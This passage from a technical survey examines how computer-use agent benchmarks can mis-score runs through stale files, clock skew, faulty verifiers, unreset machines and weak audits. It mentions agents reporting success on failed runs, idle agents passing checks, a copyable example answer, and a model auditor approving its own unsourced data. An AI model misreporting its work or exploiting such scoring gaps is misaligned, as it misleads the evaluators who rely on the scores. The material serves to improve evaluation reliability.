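The comparison also works only if both times come from the same clock. The clocks on the host (the physical computer) and the guest (the virtual machine running on it) can differ. Suppose the harness records the start as 10:00 on the host while the guest's clock is ten minutes slow. A report the agent saves five minutes into the run is dated 9:55, and the verifier rejects it. If the guest's clock is ten minutes fast, a file written five minutes before the start is dated 10:05 and looks new. Gym-Anything's setup script writes the timestamp inside the guest, which avoids the problem as long as the verifier compares it with file dates from the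 same guest. A correction to the guest's clock between the two readings could still make the comparison wrong.

As with the Android Studio task, restoring a snapshot saved after setup brings back an old start timestamp. This is often harmless, because the restored disk also lacks the report, but files outside the snapshot can cause a false pass. Suppose someone saves the Aerobridge task on 1 March and restores it on 1 April. If the Documents folder is on the host, it could contain a report that an agent saved on 20 March. That file is later than the restored timestamp, so it passes the comparison even though it was saved twelve days before the run.

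This is an inference from how Aggarwal and colleagues describe their checkpoints. They do not report observing this failure. They also do not say what a restored guest's clock does. If the snapshot includes the machine's memory, the clock might continue from 1 March or jump to the current date, probably depending on the virtualisation software and its settings. If it continued from March, a verifier inside the guest would still order events correctly, but one that used the host's current time would reject new work as a month old. An evaluator should test this on the actual system. Deleting the outputs and writing a new timestamp after every restore, both inside the guest, removes most of the uncertainty.

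### Comparing contents instead of dates

A content hash, like those the Android Studio task saves for its buggy files, doesn't depend on the clock. It works less well for the flight report because the correct answer is short. If Monday's "135" is still there and Tuesday's agent does the calculation properly and saves "135" again, the contents and the hash are identical. A verifier that required a changed hash would wrongly fail the agent.

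The following table compares the two methods, assuming that an old report containing "135" was present when the run began and that all clocks are correct.

| What happened in the run | Time comparison | Hash comparison | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did nothing | Reject | Reject | Fail |
| The agent did the calculation and saved "135" over the old file | Accept | Reject | Pass |
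| The agent opened the old file and saved it again | Accept | Reject | Fail |
| The agent wrote "135 minutes" in a new file and replaced the old one with it, but gave it an old date | Reject | Accept | Pass |
| A background program added a blank line to the old file | Accept | Accept | Fail |

Each method gives the wrong verdict in some rows, and neither handles the last one. Deleting the old report before the run removes the ambiguity in every row except the unusual one with the old date. Hashes are more useful when the task requires a file to be present from the start, as with the buggy source code, because the setup script can't delete such a file. They can also reveal changes to input files. If the hash of `visit_notes.json` changed during the OpenOffice task, the agent or some other program must have altered the source data.

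### What the export script has to handle

For the flight report, the export script's output might look like this:

```
{
  "report_exists": true,
  "report_modified": 1775000412,
  "task_start": 1775000000,
  "report_text": "135"
}
```

The dates show that the report changed 412 seconds after the start. Keeping both the dates and the original text lets an evaluator see later why the verifier reached its verdict.

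If the report is missing, the script should write `"report_exists": false` and finish normally, since a missing report is a legitimate result and usually means the agent failed. This is fair only if the instruction states where to save the report. Anthropic's guide mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which showed that an agent could fail through no fault of its own when the tests expected a script at a path the task had not specified. The Aerobridge instruction gives the full path, so an agent that saves the report elsewhere has made a mistake.

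An agent may also type "135" into an editor and stop without saving, which leaves the report on disk missing or empty. The agent should fail, because the instruction says to save the total. An export script that pressed the save shortcut before collecting the file would do part of the task for the agent and turn the fail into a pass. OS-Omni scores only what the software has stored, because a document can look finished while its exported file is wrong. The export script should still wait briefly for the editor to finish writing, or it may collect an incomplete file from an agent that did save.

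A crash is more serious because it can leave the verifier without any evidence. The verifier may then score Monday's run again if the old JSON file is still there, but if the file is gone, a careful verifier can report that the export failed. A crash halfway through can also leave incomplete JSON, so a common precaution is to write the data to a temporary file and give it the expected name only when it is complete. In Gym-Anything, a verifier program can also copy files out of the environment or run commands inside it, so it could read the report directly instead of relying on the JSON file. It would still have to check the report's date.

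Errors are hardest to notice when the JSON is valid but its contents are wrong. The export script might read a misspelled path and store an empty string, or it might name a field `total` when the verifier reads `total_minutes`. A script that extracts the first number from "October 2023: 135 minutes" would store 2023, and the verifier would fail a correct report. Replacing a missing number with zero is also risky, because zero is the right answer for an operator that did not fly that month. The verifier should therefore distinguish a missing value from zero, and the instruction should specify whether the file may contain words as well as the number.

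Similar parsing errors have affected published scores. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. A researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive agent program. It is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from fixing the grader. In the Aerobridge task, accepting a range from 133 to 137 prevents scoring errors caused by small rounding differences, but not those caused by a script that reads the wrong number.

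### Programs and screenshots as verifiers

Aggarwal and colleagues compared their screenshot checklist and model-written programs with human judges. They also tested a vision-language model that gives a single pass-or-fail verdict. All 60 runs came from Gemini 3 Flash. The checklist verifier also receives facts about the correct answer. For the flight report, the checklist items include finding the operator's flights, selecting those from October, viewing their times and saving the right total.

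| Verifier | Agreement with humans | Runs out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot checklist with answer facts | 93.3% | 56 |
| Vision-language model giving a single pass or fail | 81.7% | 49 |
| Program written by a model to inspect the final state | 43.3% | 26 |

With only 60 runs, the true rate for programs could plausibly be from about 32% to 56%, but the gap between programs and the checklist is far too large to be due to chance.

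The paper's main explanation, that the programs could not read the agents' output files, seems incomplete. On the full test set, Gemini 3 Flash passed 22.6% of the tasks according to the checklist. If the 60 runs had a similar pass rate, a program that failed every run would have agreed with the humans about three quarters of the time. Unreadable files should mostly produce fails, so they can't easily explain agreement as low as 43.3%. Some programs may also have passed runs that the humans rejected, or agreement may have required similar scores as well as the same verdict. A count of false passes and false fails would help settle this.

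The result is evidence against programs that a model writes and nobody tests. It is weaker evidence against careful programs, and Aggarwal and colleagues think that manually written ones could give stronger guarantees. Most tasks in Gym Anything use a program unless the evaluator selects the checklist with `--verifier-mode vlm_checklist`. Someone who keeps the task's own setting may therefore get scores that are not comparable with the published ones and are more vulnerable to a stale "135".

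Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *CUA-GYM*, a system that generates training tasks for computer-use agents. They use programs to assign rewards because they consider judgments by vision-language models too noisy for training. But they still check the programs against such judgments. A strong model attempts each task several times, and both a program and a vision-language model score every attempt. If the two average scores differ too much, they send the task back for repair and drop it if two rounds do not help.

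This comparison would work well on the flight report, because the way the verifiers disagree gives a clue to the fault. If a stale file was present and the agent did nothing, the program would report a pass while the screenshots showed that no one had opened Aerobridge. If the document was unsaved, the program would report a fail while the screen showed "135". Agreement is weaker evidence, because both verifiers could accept a number that the agent had copied from an old file.

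### A run that must fail and a run that must pass

Two control runs can test the setup script, the export script and the verifier together. A do-nothing run must fail, and a run with a reference solution must pass. In the notation used earlier, the do-nothing run tests g(s₀), and the reference run tests g on a correctly finished state.

Wang and colleagues accept a task only if its scoring program gives the start state exactly 0.0 and the finished state exactly 1.0. One AI agent builds the two states on separate virtual machines. A second agent writes the scoring program without seeing the first agent's scripts, so the program has to test for the result and can't just repeat the construction steps. If the agents don't achieve both scores within five rounds, the system rejects the task.

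Requiring exactly zero is stricter than requiring a fail. Suppose the Aerobridge verifier gave 20 points out of 100 for the existence of a report and 80 for the right total. An empty report left by the setup script would earn an idle agent 20 points. The verdict would still be a fail, but the agent's average score would be too high. Wang and colleagues also scan each scoring program for six forbidden patterns, including giving points for a file's existence without checking its contents and returning a fixed success score without inspecting the environment.

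On some tasks, doing nothing is part of the right answer, as with the requests in τ-bench that an agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Testing a do-nothing agent first would have exposed the problem. The remedy is to require evidence of work, such as a reply that explains the refusal. The flight-report task already requires this, because the agent must produce a file containing "0" even if the operator had no flights in October.

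On a new machine, the do-nothing run will fail as it should, but only because no old report exists, so it does not test the deletion step. A better sequence is to complete the reference run, reset the environment exactly as the harness does between scored runs, and then run the idle agent. If the reset does not work, the reference solution's "135" will still be there and the idle agent will pass. An evaluator can also place an old report in the folder before the setup script starts. To test the time comparison separately, the evaluator would have to switch off the deletion for one run, since otherwise there would be no old file to check.

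Gym Anything's `verify task` command needs no agent and amounts to a do-nothing run. It can start from cached disks or from snapshots that include memory, so this control run can use the same kind of saved state as the scored runs. This is necessary for finding a fault that exists only in the snapshot.

A reference run can be as simple as a one-line script that writes "135" to the correct path. This tests the export script and the verifier on a successful result, which a run on the unsolved task cannot do. It does not show that Aerobridge loads, that the two flights are in the database or that an agent could find them. To show these things, the reference solution has to open the application, read the flight times and save the total using the agent account. A third run with a wrong total, such as 90 for the longer flight alone, would confirm that the verifier checks the number.

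Shen and colleagues include what they call oracle variants of OS-Omni tasks for debugging. These would be particularly useful because people completed only 77.3% of the tasks in the first release. A passing reference solution would show that a task's evaluator accepts at least one answer, though the task might still be unclear or unreasonably difficult for a person.

Tasks can pass both control runs and still be faulty. In CUA-GYM, about 36,500 tasks gave the right score in both the start and finished states. A panel of language models then rejected about 3,100 of them, mainly for faulty setups, scoring programs or instructions. Trial runs by a strong model removed another 1,278, which the model either could not solve or solved too easily. Together, these two checks removed about 12% of the tasks.

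## Environments that failed their audit: Odoo, SeisComP, PEBL and others

Control runs like those for the flight report can show that the scripts and the verifier work, but not what an agent first sees on the screen. In Gym-Anything, an audit agent judges this mainly from files that the creation agent collected, so an environment can fail its audit because it is faulty or only because the evidence about it is faulty. For example, an empty database can make every agent fail. A misnamed screenshot of a working database changes no score, but it leaves the evaluator unsure whether to trust the scores.

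### The auditor's instructions

In their published audit prompt, Aggarwal and colleagues ask whether the right application is open, whether it is in the state the instruction describes, and whether the screenshots show that an agent could complete the task. The auditor must ignore code comments, prefer screenshots to written claims, and treat missing screenshots, especially of the start state, as "by far the most severe issue".

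Under this last rule, the auditor treats an environment as broken if a missing screenshot leaves its start state unproven. Some sound environments will fail as a result. That seems acceptable, since retaking the screenshots takes little effort and a broken task can spoil the score of every agent that attempts it.

The audit prompt is less strict about verifiers, the programs that score the agent. In the audit of Odoo, an open-source business program, the auditor did not object to placeholder verifiers because its instructions allow them. An environment can therefore pass its audit before anyone has written a working verifier for it.

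### Faulty evidence about working software

The Odoo environment has five tasks in the program's sales module. In one, the agent must create a new sales lead, starting from the "pipeline", a board that shows the existing leads. The file `create_lead_start_state.png` should show this board, but it shows the empty form that appears only after someone clicks "New". The setup script opens the correct page, and a separate screenshot shows the board working, so an agent would most likely have started in the right place and its score would not have been affected. Even if the form had been open, the agent would have been only one click ahead.

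A second file, meant to show the board after all five tasks, contains the same empty form. The auditor rated both files as critical problems but still passed the environment "with moderate issues". That verdict is reasonable for the software, but it fits poorly with the rule that bad start-state evidence is the most serious fault. Aggarwal and colleagues say that the audit led to fixes before the environment entered the benchmark, but they publish only one round of it, so there is no second audit to confirm them.

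The case also shows a weakness in the preference for screenshots. A screenshot shows what was on a screen at some moment, but it doesn't establish that this was the start screen of a particular task. Here the creation agent made that claim through the file name it chose, and the auditor caught the mistake because the picture contradicted the name. A screenshot of the right board, taken before a later setup step deleted the leads, would probably have passed.

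It would be safer for the setup script to take the screenshot automatically as its last step. The scripts for Mattermost, a team-messaging platform, saved screenshots inside the virtual machine, but the creation agent never copied them into the evidence folder.

For SeisComP, the earthquake-monitoring software, that folder was empty. The setup scripts looked well structured, but the auditor had no proof that the two programs in the tasks would open or that the station and earthquake data had arrived. By the second round, the creation agent had supplied screenshots. One showed five Indonesian stations, and another showed the magnitude-7.5 Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024. The auditor matched the earthquake to the US Geological Survey's catalogue, and the environment passed.

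Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that SeisComP had worked all along and that the creation agent had only skipped the documentation. If so, an agent tested after the first round would have had a working system and received a sound score. But nobody could have known this at the time, because the evidence folder would have been just as empty if the station download had failed. In that case, the tested agent would have found an empty list and probably received a false fail. The creation agent may also have made small repairs while taking the screenshots.

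### Tasks that could not work as written

The environment for PEBL, a toolkit for psychology experiments, had good evidence, but its task instruction gave the wrong keys. The agent had to run the Eriksen flanker task, which involves reporting the direction of a central arrow, and complete a few practice trials. The agent was instructed to use the left and right arrow keys, but a screenshot of the experiment's own instruction screen showed that it accepted only the left and right shift keys.

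An agent that followed the instruction exactly could not have completed a single trial and would have received a false fail, while one that trusted the screen instead could have passed. The score would have depended partly on whether the agent was willing to depart from the user's instruction, which the task was not meant to measure.

After the audit, the creation agent removed the key names and referred the agent being tested to the on-screen instructions. The task passed its second audit. That audit records the change of wording but no completed trial with the shift keys, though the repair is simple enough that there is little doubt it works.

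Three of the five tasks for Visallo, a platform for investigative analysis, assumed that data was already in the system, but no script loaded any, and a screenshot of the dashboard read "NO DATA". Even an agent that knew the software well would have searched an empty system and received a false fail. It might also have been unable to load the data itself, because the plugin for importing structured data was missing.

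Aggarwal and colleagues report no second round for Visallo, so it is unclear whether anyone repaired it. They later checked manually that every environment launches, but that check would not show whether Visallo had been repaired, because Visallo could display its dashboard without the data.

A bad instruction can also produce a false pass. In one task for Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, the agent had to count the DNS queries in a recording and save the number. The instruction gave "19" as an example of the format, and 19 was the correct answer. An agent could have copied it without opening the recording.

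A milder version of this problem was the most common finding across all the environments. Many instructions listed the exact menus and buttons to use, which made the tasks easier than intended. For Graphite, a monitoring tool, the creation agent replaced the list of clicks with a statement of the goal, and the task passed the second audit.

PEBL, SeisComP and Graphite are the only applications for which the paper shows both rounds, and Aggarwal and colleagues describe these reports as "recovered". According to the Gym Anything documentation, every round writes its report to the same file name, so a later report probably overwrites the earlier one, which may explain why there are so few pairs. The three pairs show that the loop can repair a serious fault, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

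### Auditing with the same model or a different one

In the ten-application comparison of auditors, the model that had built the environment (self-audit) and a different model (cross-model audit) used the same prompt. Both caught every critical issue, and the cross-model audits found an average of 2.1 more issues, mostly minor. The paper describes three of the ten applications in detail, the last of which is OpenELIS, a system for managing medical laboratories.

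| Application | Both audits found | Only the cross-model audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Visallo | No data for three tasks; no import plugin | An input file in a different folder from the one in the instruction; mismatched versions of the search software; a dependence on an unofficial download |
| Mattermost | A different web browser from the one expected | No start screenshot for one task; start pictures left inside the machine; messages without replies or attachments |
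| OpenELIS | No laboratory results for a task about validating results; an unreliable login page at the start | Patient records from a fixed list in the code; a failed search for the test "Creatinine" during setup |

Some of these additional findings could change a score. Visallo's setup script puts the input file in the Documents folder, so an agent that looks for it on the desktop will not find it. The missing creatinine test may make part of another OpenELIS task impossible. The self-audit of Mattermost missed the absence of a start screenshot, which the prompt ranks among the most serious faults. The result that both audits caught every critical fault therefore depends on which faults count as critical.

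The OpenELIS patient records show why the auditor has to ignore comments. Comments in the code attributed the records to real demographic data from the World Health Organization. In the self-audit, the model rated the data as good. In the cross-model audit, a different model read the code itself and found a list with no outside source. Both auditors had been told to distrust comments, so the instruction alone was not enough. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to challenge its own earlier output.

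The paper lists Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for both building and auditing the released environments, so most environments were probably audited by the model that built them or a closely related one.

Ten applications are also a small sample, and the comparison had no independent list of faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a list for 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and the researchers divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five language models then audited the original instructions, reference solutions, scoring rules and environment settings. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly identified 13 of the 24 issues, and the five models together identified 20.

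These figures do not give a miss rate for Gym-Anything, because Tu and colleagues audited text and code, not screens, and left operating-system and web benchmarks to future work. But one of the models that Gym-Anything used missed almost half of a known set of issues, so both auditors may well have missed other serious faults in the ten applications.

Using more models also creates more work for experts, who still have to decide which findings are real. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates. Some will be worth checking. For example, all five models noticed that one reference solution silently dropped two samples. The expert reviewers had not marked this omission as a problem.

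### The start-screen filter

Tasks that a cheaper model writes in bulk get only the start-screen check, which the framework runs with Gemini 3 Flash. The framework takes the screenshot itself, so a mistake like Odoo's mislabelled file cannot happen.

In the trial of this check, 88.9% of the tasks written from worked examples passed, against 55.2% of those written without them. To find out why, Aggarwal and colleagues compared the tasks for three applications. The setup scripts written from examples prepared data, for example by downloading astronomical images or filling several database tables, while many of the others only started the application and opened a web page. The tasks written without examples were also shorter and simpler, so greater difficulty cannot explain why more of them started incorrectly.

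In the full collection, this filter and another for near-duplicates removed about a quarter of the tasks.

The 88.9% is a rate of plausible first screens, and the share of tasks that an agent can complete is probably lower. The filter should catch Visallo's empty dashboard if that is the first screen. It would probably miss PEBL's wrong keys, because the correct ones appear only once the experiment is open. It would also miss the absent laboratory results in OpenELIS if the task starts at the login page.

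### Why one screenshot cannot prove hidden state

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, puts this limit in mathematical form. Let S be what the screen shows, and let Y be 1 if the hidden state is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the screenshot contains no information about the hidden part, then for any checker that sees only this picture

P(accept and Y = 0 | S) = P(accept | S) × P(Y = 0 | S)

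The checker's decision is then independent of the environment's actual state. Suppose 10% of the environments showing a certain login page lack the records behind it. Then 10% of those the checker accepts will also lack them, and a better model will not lower that figure. Abrich makes this argument about an agent's finished work, but it applies equally to a start state.

Abrich also tested a small vision-language model on 120 recorded desktop runs, including 57 that had failed although the agent reported success. Given one screenshot, the model separated failures from successes with a score of 0.523, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version trained on pairs of first and last screenshots scored 0.79 on 160 runs in applications that were new to it. Abrich attributes about 45% of the silent failures to files, mail folders and settings that the screenshots could not show. Abrich works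 for the company behind the verification tool in the paper, but screenshots would miss this information however well the tool performs.

Programs that read the application's state directly can score tasks more accurately than a language model working from screenshots and the record of actions. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with human judges on 120 finished tasks. The programs agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and the language model on 95. Some errors were almost invisible, such as two entries in one spreadsheet cell instead of in neighbouring cells.

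This seems to contradict the poor results of the model-written programs in Gym-Anything. The results probably differ because Wei and colleagues tested their programs against the real applications and repaired them. In 450 trial tasks, the program's verdict differed from a model's reference verdict 159 times, and the program was at fault in 76 of those cases. Some questions still require pictures, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right two boxes.

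The comparison concerns final states, but the same kind of program could inspect a start state. A query that counted Visallo's records would have returned zero. A query would not have helped with PEBL, because its software and data were fine. Only an attempt at the task would have exposed the wrong keys, though pressing an arrow key once would have been enough. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and Singh, 2026), a framework for environments that change during a task, includes a broader test. Before any agent runs, it checks that the task remains solvable and that the grader can distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect.

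## WindowsAgentArena-V2: restoring the machine and checking it before each task

In 2025, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University added a pre-run check to a Windows benchmark and published figures on how many faulty starts it prevented. Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft had introduced the original benchmark in *WINDOWS AGENTARENA* (2024). It contains 154 tasks in everyday programs such as the VLC media player, the Chrome browser and the code editor VS Code. The Microsoft team adapted about two thirds of the tasks from OSWorld, a similar benchmark that runs mainly on Linux.

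*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2026) tested its trained agent on WindowsAgentArena-V2, a revised version of WindowsAgentArena. The agent beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a relative 10%, a lead that could easily be distorted if tasks began with the machine in a faulty state.

### How one task changes the next

The original benchmark ran Windows 11 in a virtual machine. A short script set up each task, for example by opening a program or downloading a file. But the harness did not reset the machine between tasks, so if an agent changed a setting in one task, the change carried over to the next.

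One VLC task asks the agent to set the recordings folder to the Desktop. Its setup script opens VLC and clicks once on the screen. Its verifier reads VLC's settings file and checks whether the recordings folder is `C:\Users\Docker\Desktop`. Neither step resets the folder to its original value. In their appendix, Bonatti and colleagues describe verifiers in general as checking for differences from the initial state, but this one checks only the final value. If the folder is already the Desktop, an agent that does nothing will pass.

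Two VS Code tasks show why the order of tasks then matters. One asks the agent to install the Python extension, and the other asks it to install Pylance, an add-on that analyses Python code. The Python extension installs Pylance by default. Suppose an agent can do the Python task but gives up on the Pylance task, whose verifier looks for Pylance among the installed extensions.

| Order on one machine | Python task | Pylance task | Score |
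|---|---|---|---|
| Python first, no reset | Pass | False pass | 2 of 2 |
| Pylance first, no reset | Pass | Fail | 1 of 2 |
| Either order, with a reset between | Pass | Fail | 1 of 2 |

The agent has the same skills in all three rows. The example assumes that the setup script for the Pylance task does not uninstall the add-on first.

An earlier task can also make the next one harder. In another VLC task, the agent must hide the toolbar at the bottom of the window. It can do this by switching to VLC's minimal view, which also hides the menus. If the next task is to play the first half of a video repeatedly, the agent starts without the usual controls. It may know the keyboard shortcut that brings them back, or it may spend its remaining steps looking for them. An agent that failed the toolbar task would not have this problem, so succeeding at one task can lower the score on the next.

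The number of machines also affects how many earlier tasks could interfere with later ones. For cloud runs, Bonatti and colleagues divide the tasks evenly among several virtual machines, which they start and shut down with each experiment. If one machine runs all 154 tasks in sequence, there are 11,781 pairs in which an earlier task could affect a later one. With 50 machines, each running three or four tasks, there are only 162 such pairs, and with 154 machines there are none. Most pairs are harmless. A calculator task, for example, is unlikely to affect a spreadsheet. Even so, two laboratories could test the same agent on the same tasks and get different scores because one rented more machines.

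### Restore, install, inspect

He and colleagues restored a snapshot of the virtual machine before each task, installed software that some tasks needed but the machine lacked, and added a validator that inspects the start state. The order of the first two changes matters because restoring a snapshot removes any program installed after the snapshot was saved.

A task can still start in the wrong state after the machine is restored. In the VLC task, the setup script launches the program and clicks before waiting. On a slow computer, the click may land on the desktop because the VLC window has not opened yet. The script clicks at (960, 540), the centre of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, although Bonatti and colleagues describe screenshots of 1440 by 900. On a screen of that size, the point is visible but off-centre. Faults like these would help explain why the share of faulty starts depended on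 the hardware.

The validator combines fixed rules with a language model. If it finds a fault, the harness restarts the environment, up to three times. For the VLC task, a suitable rule would check that VLC is running and that its name appears in the front window's title. The original harness already collects window titles for the agent, so this check would need little new code. Such a rule is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it finds only the faults its author thought of. A language model might also detect an unexpected dialog covering the player, but it might mistake a harmless notification for a fault.

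The validator checks the machine before the agent's first action, so a restart cannot depend on how well the agent is doing. Restarting only the runs that looked bad halfway through would give some agents extra attempts.

According to He and colleagues, between 10% and 30% of starts were faulty before the change, depending on the hardware, and fewer than 5% were faulty afterwards. In the original benchmark of 154 tasks, 30% is about 46 tasks and 5% is seven or eight.

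### What is left after three restarts

He and colleagues do not report how they counted faulty starts or how often the validator was wrong. Some arithmetic shows why both matter. Let f be the chance that a start is faulty, and suppose each restart is independent of the last. The first start and three restarts make four attempts, and the chance that all four are faulty is

f⁴ = 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008

or 0.8%. On the better hardware, where f is 0.1, it is 0.01%. The extra work is modest. At f = 0.3, a task needs an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 ≈ 1.42 starts.

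Restarting the machine doesn't fix a missing program, so a task with this fault has a faulty start every time. Its chance of a faulty start is 1, and 1⁴ is still 1. The validator can also fail to detect a faulty start, in which case the harness never restarts the machine. The table compares three situations that all begin with 30% faulty starts.

| Situation | Tasks still faulty at the end |
|---|---|
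| All faults are temporary, and the validator catches every one | 0.8% |
| 4% of tasks have a permanent fault, the other faults are temporary, and the validator catches every one | 4.5% |
| All faults are temporary, but the validator misses one faulty start in ten | 4.6% |

All three results fit the reported bound of 5%, but they require different fixes. In the second situation, the validator has flagged every remaining fault, so an evaluator can list the affected tasks and fix them. In the third, the validator has approved most of the remaining faulty machines, so an agent will run on them without anyone knowing about the faults. If the researchers counted only the starts that the validator rejected, their figure would not include these faults.

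The 0.8% figure for temporary faults also assumes that restarts fail independently. Four restarts within a few minutes on an overloaded computer will probably run into the same overload, so the true figure is likely to be somewhat higher. Recording the reason for each rejection would help, because a task that fails four times for the same reason probably needs a repair, while one that fails for varying reasons may only need a faster computer or a longer wait.

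Testing the validator on known faults would give better evidence of its accuracy. Someone could close VLC, remove a program or cover a window on a few dozen machines, leave the same number unchanged, and see which ones the validator rejects. This would measure both missed faults and false alarms. A false alarm usually causes only a restart, but four on the same task can remove it from the benchmark.

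### What a snapshot cannot restore

Restoring a snapshot also restores any fault saved in it. Licensing rules prevented Bonatti and colleagues from distributing a Windows image, so each laboratory has to build its own and may introduce its own mistakes. Microsoft's *Setting up UFO with OSWorld (Windows)*, a guide to running the company's UFO agent on Windows tasks, explains how to build a 30-gigabyte image from a 90-day trial of Windows 11. The guide warns users not to touch the machine during preparation, since the effect of a stray click could be saved in the image and carried into every later run.

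A less visible problem is that this edition of Windows shuts the computer down every hour once its trial period ends. An image that worked in January could start to interrupt runs in May, even if nobody had changed it. Restoring the image would not help, because its trial period would still be over. The validator might not detect the problem, since the desktop and the application can look normal for most of the hour.

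Restoring the snapshot also doesn't reset anything stored outside the machine. One task in the original benchmark asks the agent to add the Dota 2 soundtrack to a shopping cart on Steam, an online game shop. If the agent is signed in to an account, the cart may be stored on Steam's servers, and the soundtrack may still be in it when the next agent starts the task.

Another task asks for a flight from Mumbai to Stockholm next Monday. The correct date changes every week, and the travel site can change its pages at any time. Some of the original verifiers also use the web to check answers, so an online change could make the score wrong even if the machine started in the correct state. A restart may get past a brief outage, but it cannot restore an earlier version of a website.

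### Rebuilding the start state in STAGE-Claw

Where tasks change calendars, notes, reminders and email, a builder may have to restore each application separately. *STAGE-Claw*, released in June 2026, gives its builders four steps for this:

1. Check the prerequisites and create the folders.
2. Put in the files, records and settings that the task needs.
3. Verify that the result matches the intended start state.
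4. Document how to tear down or reset the environment, so that the task can run again from a clean state.

The instructions also require the builder to record why a step failed instead of silently skipping it. A separate AI agent then builds each environment twice from a clean state and compares the two builds. It compares records called "snapshots", which describe the applications' contents but cannot be used to restore anything. These records are less complete for some applications than for others.

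| Part of the environment | What the record contains | A difference it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task folder | Hashes of all file paths and contents | A changed file outside the folder |
| Calendar | Events from today to 30 days ahead | A missing event from last week |
| Reminders | Names | A wrong due date |
| Notes | Titles | Different text under the same title |
| Email | Counts and status of task-related messages | One message in place of another |

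The calendar window moves with the current date, so by June the record no longer includes events on 4 May 2026, the day for which one task requests a morning briefing. Two rebuilds could then match even if one lacked that day's appointments. A match also shows only that the procedure is consistent. If the setup leaves out the same file both times, the records will be identical, and only the builder's own check in step 3 can catch the omission.

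The checking agent combines the result of the rebuild test with ratings for the task's structure, scoring and difficulty into a total out of 100, and accepts tasks that score above 80. Depending on the weights, a task with an unreliable start state could fail the rebuild test and still be accepted. Human reviewers then apply a stricter rule, revising or excluding any task that fails a mandatory criterion, including reproducibility. They kept 40 of 46 candidates.

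Before each scored run, the harness resets the initial state and rebuilds the environment from the builder's guide. A run counts only if the rebuild was correct and the evaluation finished. Each model's score comes from its first valid run on each task. The researchers do not report how many runs were discarded, so it is hard to judge how reliable the rebuilding was.

They also ran the tasks one at a time to prevent conflicts in the calendar, email and reminders, which suggests that separate runs shared some applications or accounts. In that case, the reset instructions have to undo the agent's mistakes as well as its correct work. A script that deletes the meeting from the work calendar will miss a meeting that the agent put in the family calendar by mistake.

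## OSWorld-Verified: slow loading, changed websites and blocked connections

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark from which Microsoft's researchers adapted most of their Windows tasks, had similar trouble with its start states. It has 369 tasks for an Ubuntu Linux desktop with everyday programs such as the LibreOffice office suite and the Chrome browser. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12.24%.

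The OSWorld team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, outside users still reported about 300 problems. Many concerned vague instructions or overly strict scoring. Others concerned the environment, where programs loaded too slowly, websites changed and servers refused connections. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, describes the repair in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The work took about ten people roughly two months, and the lab released the corrected version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

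Agents have since overtaken the human result. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026, lists an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed in first place with 90.2%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 86.0%.

In June 2026 the lab and its partners released a harder successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned an average partial score of 54.8%. The official board had not changed by early September, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists much higher scores for newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra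 has a partial score of 72.6%. The two models' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading while OpenAI used only an offline subset.

### Eight presses of the down key

One task in the original benchmark tells the agent to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the place in a document where the cursor is. The setup opens the document in Writer, LibreOffice's word processor, and positions the cursor with this command:

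```
pyautogui.press("down", presses=8, interval=0.01)
```

PyAutoGUI is a Python library that simulates the mouse and keyboard. Eight key presses should move the cursor from the first line to the ninth. They take roughly a tenth of a second in total and go to whichever window is active. If Writer is still loading, they have no effect on the document, which then opens with the cursor on the first line.

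A capable agent will follow the instructions and paste the picture on the first line, but a verifier that checks for it on the ninth line will wrongly record a failure. If Writer becomes ready partway through the setup sequence, the cursor may stop on the third or fourth line, so the start state can differ between runs.

The fault would be hard to spot in a screenshot because the only sign is the position of the blinking text cursor, which may be invisible when the screenshot is taken. A start-screen filter like Gym-Anything's would probably accept the task, since the right document is open in the right program. A pre-run check could read the cursor's position through LibreOffice's scripting interface. Setting the position through the same interface would make the key presses unnecessary.

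Even if all eight presses arrive, the cursor can end up in the wrong place. The down key moves the cursor one displayed line at a time, and a substitute font can change where the lines in a paragraph break. XLANG Lab installed the fonts that Writer and presentation tasks need because missing fonts could spoil the formatting. This may also have prevented cursor errors.

### Fixed waits and readiness signals

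The simplest remedy for slow loading is to make the setup script pause for a fixed number of seconds before it presses any keys. XLANG Lab had to adjust these pauses repeatedly for different types of cloud machine. A pause that is long enough on one computer can be too short on a slower one, so this method tends to favour laboratories with faster hardware.

The alternative is to wait for a readiness signal, as Gym-Anything's setup scripts do for web applications, and to give up after a time limit. Suppose that nine launches in ten take 5 seconds and the tenth takes 55. For 361 tasks, the invented figures work out like this:

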